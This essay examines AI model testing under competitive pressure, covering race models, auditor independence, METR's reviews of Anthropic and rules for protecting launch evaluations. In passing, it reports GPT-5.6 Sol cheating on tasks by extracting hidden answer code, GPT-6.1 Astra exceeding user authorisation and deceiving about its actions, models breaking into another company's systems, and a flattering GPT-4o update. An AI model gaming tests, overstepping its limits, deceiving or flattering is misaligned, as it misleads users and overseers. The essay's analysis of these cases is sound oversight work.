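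Sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. Some testers evaluated a checkpoint, an intermediate version that OpenAI then trained further. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models, to see whether extra training could make them help someone build a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

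OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The report has eight sources, which is a lot for a story like this, but the other outlets were repeating it, so they don't corroborate it. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be uneven, because six months could cover all of OpenAI's testing, while "days" describes how long some testers had. The complaints were mainly about dangerous misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary human ratings. Still, a short testing period is worrying because, according to Windows Central, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

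### Reported testing periods since then

The best public evidence on testing periods comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two months later. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models* quotes METR as saying that it tested them "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

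METR's later reports describe its access in more detail but don't say how long it had for testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw reasoning, which partly addresses the complaint about checkpoints. So there is good evidence that some testing periods were very short in early 2025, but not that they have kept shrinking.

### Why human evaluation takes calendar time

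A developer can finish an automated test sooner by using more computers. Human evaluation is harder to speed up because people need to learn the task, do it and sort out their disagreements.

Suppose a developer wants doctors to compare 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair takes an hour, and each doctor can spare five hours a week. The table uses invented figures to show how long the work might take.

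| Step | 40 doctors | 200 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit the doctors | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Train them and test the guidelines | 1 week | 1 week |
| Rate the answers | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| Repeat a sample, after a gap | 1 week | 1 week |
| Settle disagreements and audit | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |

Hiring five times as many doctors saves only four weeks. A developer could save three more weeks by recruiting and training a panel before the model exists and keeping that panel ready. But the developer can't do the last three weeks of work without the model.

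If the launch is a week away, the developer can still collect all 1,000 ratings by dropping the repeat ratings, the adjudication and the audit. The published score would look just as precise. A tight schedule also leaves no time to act on what the doctors find, because checking a corrected version takes another three weeks. Managers may have to release either the version with the known fault or a fix that nobody has tested.

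Even automated tests can depend on slow human work. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Software runs the tasks, but people sometimes have to work out why a run failed. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, staff reviewed many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found that some tasks were broken. Leaving out seven of them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR may have used the earlier checkpoint because such a review takes time.

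With GPT-5.6 Sol, human judgment mattered far more. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. More computing power would have produced more disputed runs without settling how to count them.

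Google's release pace shows how much evaluation work can accumulate. It launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon replaced Argon, which was 48 days old. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets Google's move to almost monthly releases as a response to rapid launches by OpenAI and Anthropic.

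Google's four releases in 48 days were 16 days apart on average. Google can test several models at once, so each may have had more than 16 days of testing. But at that pace, a developer whose evaluations take ten weeks must run four or five at once. If the supply of good specialists is limited, each evaluation gets fewer of them.

### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much safety developers would give up to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known attempt, models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

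Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions in determining who wins.

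Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At this level, no team can do better by changing its precautions alone.

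Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts in deciding who wins (high µ), because the winner is then likely to be strong enough not to need shortcuts. The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. A later paper, *Information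 Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this result, since teams that learn they are far apart may compete less.

Some of these assumptions fit model releases well. A rival can launch while a developer is still testing, and developers can see from public rankings how close they are to each other. But more than one chatbot developer can win, because customers also buy the second-best model. Every developer also gets another chance within months, so losing one round matters much less than the highest value of e implies.

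The model also unrealistically assumes that a team that causes a disaster loses everything. This makes it too optimistic, because such a loss would give teams a strong reason to be careful. In contrast, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days and kept its business, while some of the harm fell on users. The formulas are therefore useful for understanding the direction of competition's effect, but the percentages aren't forecasts for chatbots.

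*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has a version closer to ordinary product launches. Developers compete over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions may get caught and earn nothing that round. If skipping tests makes a developer twice as fast as a careful rival, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. Ignoring the cost of the tests, this pays if

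(1 − p) × 2/3 > 1/2,

where p is the chance of getting caught. The developer gains if p is below 25 per cent. It probably is for a fault that users rarely notice, such as a wrong legal deadline in a well-written letter.

People don't necessarily calculate like this, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The data didn't support the predicted difference between these groups. Participants' decisions seemed to depend instead on early habit, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. The participants weren't running AI companies, but if managers react the same way, warning them that a fault is more serious may do little to change a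 launch date.

### When developers wait

Developers don't always rush, even when they are behind. Google's chief executive said that its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June 2026. In early September, the company was still testing it, while people in the industry questioned whether Google could catch up. Google may have been trying to improve the model's performance rather than its safety, but it accepted an embarrassing delay. Meanwhile, it released four smaller models in 106 days.

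OpenAI provides stronger counter-evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. Days earlier, its closest competitor, Anthropic, had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

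The next month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The bad results stopped the launch, so the tests served as a check on release. Neither this article nor TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* states how much of the evidence came from human testers.

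These delays came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Fear of losing staff, or of another public incident, can evidently outweigh competition. But those pressures are strongest when the danger is dramatic, and no developer is known to have held back a model for months because it flattered people or gave bad legal advice.

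Staff at both companies doubt the restraint will last. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many employees questioned whether the companies' strongest models were too powerful to release, and some feared executives would put profits first. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic made a similar point to Fortune (2026), blaming commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

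OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. The employees fear what executives might do, so their fears don't show that anyone has cut a particular test.

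The leading developers have also signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work. In the race model, an agreement like this could let every team take more precautions without falling behind. But each company has to trust that the others are slowing down too, and rivals can't see the strongest models, which are now internal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

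### Can less testing time be enough?

A shorter testing period could be harmless if each new model differs only slightly from the last. METR used this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement partly by extrapolating from earlier models, but it also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't independently verified. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lets developers who sign it skip outside evaluation of a model if they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

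This approach works for qualities that change predictably. METR was measuring capability, which had followed a fairly steady trend for years, but nobody has shown that flattery follows one. OpenAI also expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a test can detect a rise of at least three percentage points in false claims, and each of four updates adds two. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, all four will pass, even though the total rise is eight points. Comparing every update with the original model would detect the increase at the second update.

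OpenAI's main defence is automation, which can save people from checking thousands of easy cases. The company's new system for monitoring its models during training and testing uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so it can grow with the models. But experts still have to check the automated judges, which takes calendar time.

Staged release lets a developer keep testing after launch, with fewer people at risk. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to give Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, argued more broadly for learning from users, saying in Albergotti's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (2025) that "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of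 users testing something".

He is right about rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 2,000 conversations have a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users at the time, so a release to 1 per cent of them would produce about 65 cases even if each person had one conversation. But somebody has to recognise those cases. Users will report code that doesn't run much sooner than a false claim they believe, and cybersecurity specialists with early access are unlikely to be looking for flattery.

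Shorter testing is most justified for small updates whose likely faults are easy to see and reverse. If an update only makes a model run faster, a long expert evaluation could waste money. But if it changes how a chatbot talks to people, specialists need weeks to evaluate it, and neither automation nor staged release replaces that work.

### Data that would settle the question

Testing time alone is a poor measure, since 200 people can do more in a week than five can in a month. For each release, a developer would need to publish:

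- when it fixed the version it meant to launch, and when testers got that version;
- how many hours specialists, other raters and outside testers worked;
- how many ratings it repeated, adjudicated or had experts audit;
- which serious faults testers found, on which day, and whether it fixed them;
- which further faults came to light after launch.

The dates on which testers found each fault would show whether testing stopped too early. Suppose testers working steady hours find 30 faults in the first week, 12 in the second and about 5 in the third, so each week they find 40 per cent as many as the week before. If this continues, they will eventually find 50 in total. Stopping after one week would leave 20 undiscovered, compared with about one after four weeks. If testers instead found 49 of the 50 in the first three days, the developer could reasonably defend a one-week test. These counts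 would still leave out faults that testers can't recognise however long they have.

To tell whether competition shortened testing, researchers could compare similar updates by the same developer. Competition would be the likely cause if specialists spent fewer hours testing whenever a rival had just launched a model, and more faults then emerged after release. Better testing methods would be more plausible if hours fell steadily whatever rivals did, with no increase in faults. No major developer appears to publish these figures for each release.

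## Would independent evaluators have better incentives?

An outside evaluator loses no sales when a launch slips, so it has less reason than the developer to hurry or to play down a bad result. But if the developer chooses the evaluator and can drop it, the evaluator has its own reason to be lenient. Research on factory pollution audits provides the strongest evidence on how much this matters and what can be done about it.

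### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Many factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly picked 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

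- factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing one;
- auditors earned a fixed fee from a common pool;
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't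 depend on finding more honest people.

A short calculation shows why the changes work well together. Suppose an honest bad report has a chance q of losing the auditor a client whose future fees are worth R. A false report has a chance b of being exposed by a repeat measurement, which would cost the auditor P. Honesty pays if

bP > qR.

If R is $20,000, q is one half and b is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. Under random assignment, an honest report no longer loses the auditor a client, so q is zero and even a small penalty is enough. Random assignment alone would remove the reason to lie, but auditors would still need a reason to measure carefully, which the repeat measurements provide. Because the researchers made all the changes together, nobody knows how much each one contributed.

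### Credit ratings

Firms with reputations to protect can face the same problem. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. When only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

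S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from a generous rating, because the borrower was likely to bring in large fees or had weak credit. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since a borrower who pays may also give the agency more information, but better information wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but their findings agree.

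### What carries over to AI

An evaluator that hopes to work with OpenAI again has much the same incentive as an auditor who hopes a factory will hire them again next year. Arena has a similar problem because it sells analyses to the developers it ranks.

The remedy is harder to apply to chatbot evaluation. Technicians could check a pollution reading by repeating it because there is a correct value for the amount of dust in a chimney. Some chatbot faults, such as a false legal deadline, can be checked in the same way. But two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a condolence letter is tactful or cold.

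Repeat checks can still expose a lenient evaluator if somebody looks at which model the evaluator favoured in each disagreement. Suppose an evaluator compares a developer's model with an equally good rival, and honest experts agree with one another 71 per cent of the time, as they did in GDPval. If a second expert repeats 500 of an honest evaluator's comparisons, the two will disagree on about 145, and the evaluator will have favoured each model in about half of those. Now suppose the evaluator switches 10 per cent of all verdicts from the rival to the developer's model. The two will then disagree on about 166 comparisons, with the evaluator favouring the developer's model in about 108 and the rival in 58. That imbalance is much too large to be chance, even though nobody could tell which verdicts were wrong. The check would fail if the second expert had the same bias, for example because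 both wanted more work from the developer.

Random assignment also needs several evaluators who could each do the job. Gujarat had many pollution auditors, but very few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish factories, which probably helps explain why factories polluted less once auditors began reporting honestly. An AI evaluator usually reports to the public or to the developer, and the developer may not act on the findings unless the law requires it to.

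### Access, money and permission to publish

Anyone can test a chatbot after release, but evaluators need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, its training records or the company's own test results. Anthropic has published unusually detailed terms for this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has given office space, company computers and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

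METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can see | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Yes, but Anthropic can redact, and they can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | On similar terms to the second level |

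Days before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

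The levels also create an incentive. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This may be a sensible way to find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets and do good work, but SecureBio knows during its review that Anthropic will decide whether to move it up a level.

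METR doesn't depend on developers for fees. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But developers give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for use). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer could make its work harder by withdrawing them, without cancelling any contract. METR is less exposed to any one company because it works with several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

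Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is still no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and it once supplied raters for Google's Bard. This work gives it practical experience, but also a commercial interest in customers trusting AI products.

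Friendships with developers' staff can also compromise an evaluator. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

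Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings, so the point about authority is now weaker. But Anthropic set these terms voluntarily, and METR still can't stop a launch. The point about friendship still applies, and paying evaluators from a common pool wouldn't solve that problem.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published reviews are better evidence of its independence than its funding or its friendships. In the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim of a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough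 to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models' limitations can quickly become outdated as models become more capable. The limitations may also be less severe than they look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its caveats that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

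The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside evaluator who had read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter any conclusion. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predated METR's new access.

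A veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a developer, four of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers will then see 25 per cent critical reviews instead of 40 per cent. Developers benefit from the same kind of selection when they test many versions on Arena and publish one score. No METR review is known to have been blocked, but the new terms are an improvement because readers no longer have to wonder whether any were.

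METR published two more assessments in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

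METR could say that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they wouldn't if the redactions were secret, but they still can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

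METR has repeatedly published things that Anthropic would presumably rather not read, unlike the Gujarat auditors under the old system, who reported what the factory wanted. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But in both of its autumn reviews of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may well be correct, but nobody has repeated METR's work with the same access, and researchers in Gujarat could tell honest auditors from dishonest ones only by repeating their measurements.

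These reviews also cover a different subject from most human evaluation. METR looks for catastrophic risks, and SecureBio looks for help with weapons. Neither has been asked to check whether raters had enough time or whether experts agree with the raters' scores. An evaluator with METR's access could have read OpenAI's Slack discussion of HH's flattery, but would have had no reason to report it if its task was to look for catastrophic risks. No developer seems to have invited an outside body to audit its ordinary ratings.

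### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Developers have shown they will leave a vendor whose independence they doubt, but in the best-known case the concern was independence from a competitor rather than from the developer being evaluated. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the parent company of Outlier, and Scale's chief executive went to work for Meta. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also cut ties, but it said it had already been winding the work down and wanted more specialised suppliers, so its departure is weaker evidence than Google's.

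The reported worry was that Meta would learn its rivals' plans. A vendor sees a developer's unreleased products, the questions the developer wants raters to answer and the skills it is paying for. A rival that saw a sudden demand for cardiologists, for example, could guess what the developer is planning next.

Leaving Scale was the safest way for customers to guard against leaks. Planted items and expert audits don't prevent leaks, because a vendor can rate every answer perfectly and still tell its owner what it saw. If customers had mainly worried that Scale would now give them bad ratings, they could have stayed and used those checks.

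Leaving Scale did nothing to make ratings more honest. A developer that moved its work to Mercor no longer had a vendor that Meta partly owned, but the new vendor's income still depended on pleasing the developer. Developers will pay for a vendor that is independent of their rivals because they suffer if their secrets leak. They have less reason to pay for one that is independent of them, since that mostly protects users and the public, who don't choose the vendor. This helps explain why developers reacted within days to Meta's stake in Scale but have been slower to deal with their vendors' incentive to please them.

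### Proposals and agreements

Most current proposals try to give evaluators more access or more freedom to publish, but few change who chooses them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. But Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI still select their own reviewers. Companies also chose their own auditors under the old Gujarat system, until random assignment replaced that practice.

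The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to even less. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The Next Web reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer that signed could decide that outside testing of a chatbot's tone wasn't appropriate without breaking its promise.

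Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on standards for auditing AI developers. AVERI doesn't do audits itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. These levels would help customers tell a week of testing through a public API from months of testing inside the company. That is hard now because a developer can call both "external testing" in a launch announcement.

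Legal protection would let researchers test models without a developer's invitation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that developers' terms of service can forbid probing that finds faults, so a researcher risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. They ask developers to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or close their accounts. A developer that made this promise could no longer choose who examined its model, which is an advantage over embedded evaluators. But protected researchers would see only what the public sees, usually after launch, so they could have documented GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 but not prevented the release of that version.

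Nobody has yet set up the full Gujarat system for AI. It would need a common fund that developers paid into, a body outside the companies to assign evaluators, and a second team to repeat some of their work. The evaluators would also need model access that a developer couldn't withdraw after an unfavorable report.

### Cost, secrecy, delay and scarce expertise

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest companies. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year. If all six companies that signed the White House agreement paid that much into a common fund, it would have $1.2 billion a year, compared with the about $2 billion that customers were paying Mercor alone by June. At $200 an hour, the fund could pay for 6 million hours, or about 3,000 full-time specialists. Equal payments would ruin a start-up, so a fund would have to charge according to revenue.

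Secrecy is a more serious objection when an evaluator needs to know how a developer trains its models. McCandlish's argument is reasonable in that case. One possible answer is to let a second evaluator or a government body read the redacted evidence, so that more than one outsider can judge whether the conclusions follow. The objection is much weaker for human ratings, because a developer could publish how many ratings it collected, how many it had experts repeat and how often the experts disagreed, and a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Detailed guidelines may reveal product plans, but an auditor can read the guidelines without publishing them.

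Delay is a drawback of independent review, and METR's recent reviews don't show how to avoid it. Its November review of the automated research section appeared almost four months after the July date it applied to. A review that late can correct a company's public claims and influence its next decision, but it can't serve as a check on the original one. If a developer had to wait for a review like this before every launch, the delay would often do more harm than the faults the review prevented.

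An audit of ratings needn't take as long, because the auditor can check a sample while the developer's raters are still working. In the earlier example, 40 doctors took five weeks to compare 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Five independent doctors, also working five hours a week, could repeat 100 of those comparisons in four weeks, so the audit would add little or no time. This would work only if the panel was ready beforehand and the developer shared its ratings as they arrived. METR got access to an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before launch. An auditor who received the ratings that late would have to rush or ask for a delay.

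Expertise is harder to buy. A fund that could afford 3,000 specialists wouldn't find that many people who can judge whether an advanced model is hiding its abilities, and many of those who can have worked for the developers or are friends with people who do. Until there are more such experts, random assignment would mean choosing among a handful of organisations, some much less capable than METR. The shortage is less severe for ordinary human evaluation. To find out whether raters are approving dangerous medical advice or false legal deadlines, an auditor mainly needs doctors, lawyers and a good statistician, and most people in those professions have never worked for an AI company.

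## How could a company protect its own evaluations?

A developer can hire doctors, lawyers and a statistician without waiting for someone to set up an independent fund. It is harder to stop managers from overriding the experts' work to meet a launch date or sales target. Several internal rules would help, though a determined manager could get around any of them.

### Launch criteria written in advance

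A team that sees its results before setting a standard can choose one that the results meet. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on any of ten qualities, and each result has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking like a clear improvement by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one quality will seem to have improved, and the team can feature that one in the launch report. Before any ratings arrive, the company can prevent this by writing down which score matters, how many ratings it will collect, what counts as a pass and when it may repeat the test.

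Medical researchers had the same problem. A trial of a heart drug measures many things, and researchers used to be able to report whichever one improved. Since 2000, they have increasingly had to name their main outcome on a public register before the trial starts. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials on heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published later. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so many of them might have been reported as successes under the old practice.

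This was a before-and-after comparison, and ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same period, which would also make new treatments look less effective. Registration doesn't ensure that researchers follow their plans, either. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their plans and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. A developer would need somebody outside the launch team to compare the final report with the plan.

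Writing criteria takes a few days and leaves the team less free to respond to surprises. Their main weakness is that they can't cover a fault nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, could have met every criterion the company wrote. A company can also set the pass mark where it already knows the model will pass. If the tutoring company lowered its 5.5 threshold for schools to 5.2, a dated record would at least show when it did.

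### Evaluators who can block a launch

An evaluator who reports to the product manager may have to tell their boss to postpone the boss's own launch. Reporting to someone else, such as a chief risk officer or a board committee, removes that conflict. The multitask model is a reason to pay such evaluators a fixed salary, with no bonus for launches.

Other industries have given staff this power for decades. US rules require every drug manufacturer to have a quality unit with the authority to reject a batch, and a plant manager who is behind schedule can't legally overrule it. At Toyota, an assembly worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader can quickly fix the problem. Both examples show that companies can mass-produce goods while letting staff stop production or reject its output. But a chatbot's tone, unlike a drug's dose, has no correct value, and a launch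 can be blocked for weeks, while Toyota's stops usually last minutes. The power can also have little effect in practice, since US drug inspectors regularly find quality units that don't follow their own written procedures.

A chief executive will probably insist on making the final decision about a launch. The company could allow this but require the executive to sign a written reason for overruling the evaluators and send it to the board. Evaluators then couldn't delay a launch indefinitely over a minor fault, and the executive couldn't later claim not to have been warned. But if the executive overrules them every time, the evaluation is still only a metric that never stops a launch.

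### False alarms and the cost of a week

Critics usually object that evaluators with blocking powers will raise too many false alarms and burden the company with too much procedure. Evaluators have a reason to be overcautious, since people will blame them for a fault they miss but may never notice the sales lost to a needless delay.

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what a missed fault costs. Suppose an expert tester says, a week before launch, that an update seems too eager to agree with users. The company knows from experience that one such objection in ten points to a serious fault. Waiting a week while experts investigate would cost $2 million in lost sales, and the experts would find 80 per cent of serious faults. A fault that reached the public would do $40 million of damage, with $5 million falling on the company and $35 million on users. (All these figures are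 invented, and they leave out the time needed to repair a fault.)

The expected benefit of waiting is 0.1 × 0.8 × $40 million = $3.2 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of the delay. If the company counts only its own losses, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × $5 million = $400,000, a fifth of the cost. It would then wait only if the objection had at least a 50 per cent chance of being right, whereas waiting is worthwhile for everyone together once that chance exceeds about 6 per cent.

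Over ten such objections, the policy would cost $20 million and prevent an expected $32 million of damage. The company would also lose nine weeks to false alarms, so the policy would look like bureaucracy to anyone who counted only the lost time.

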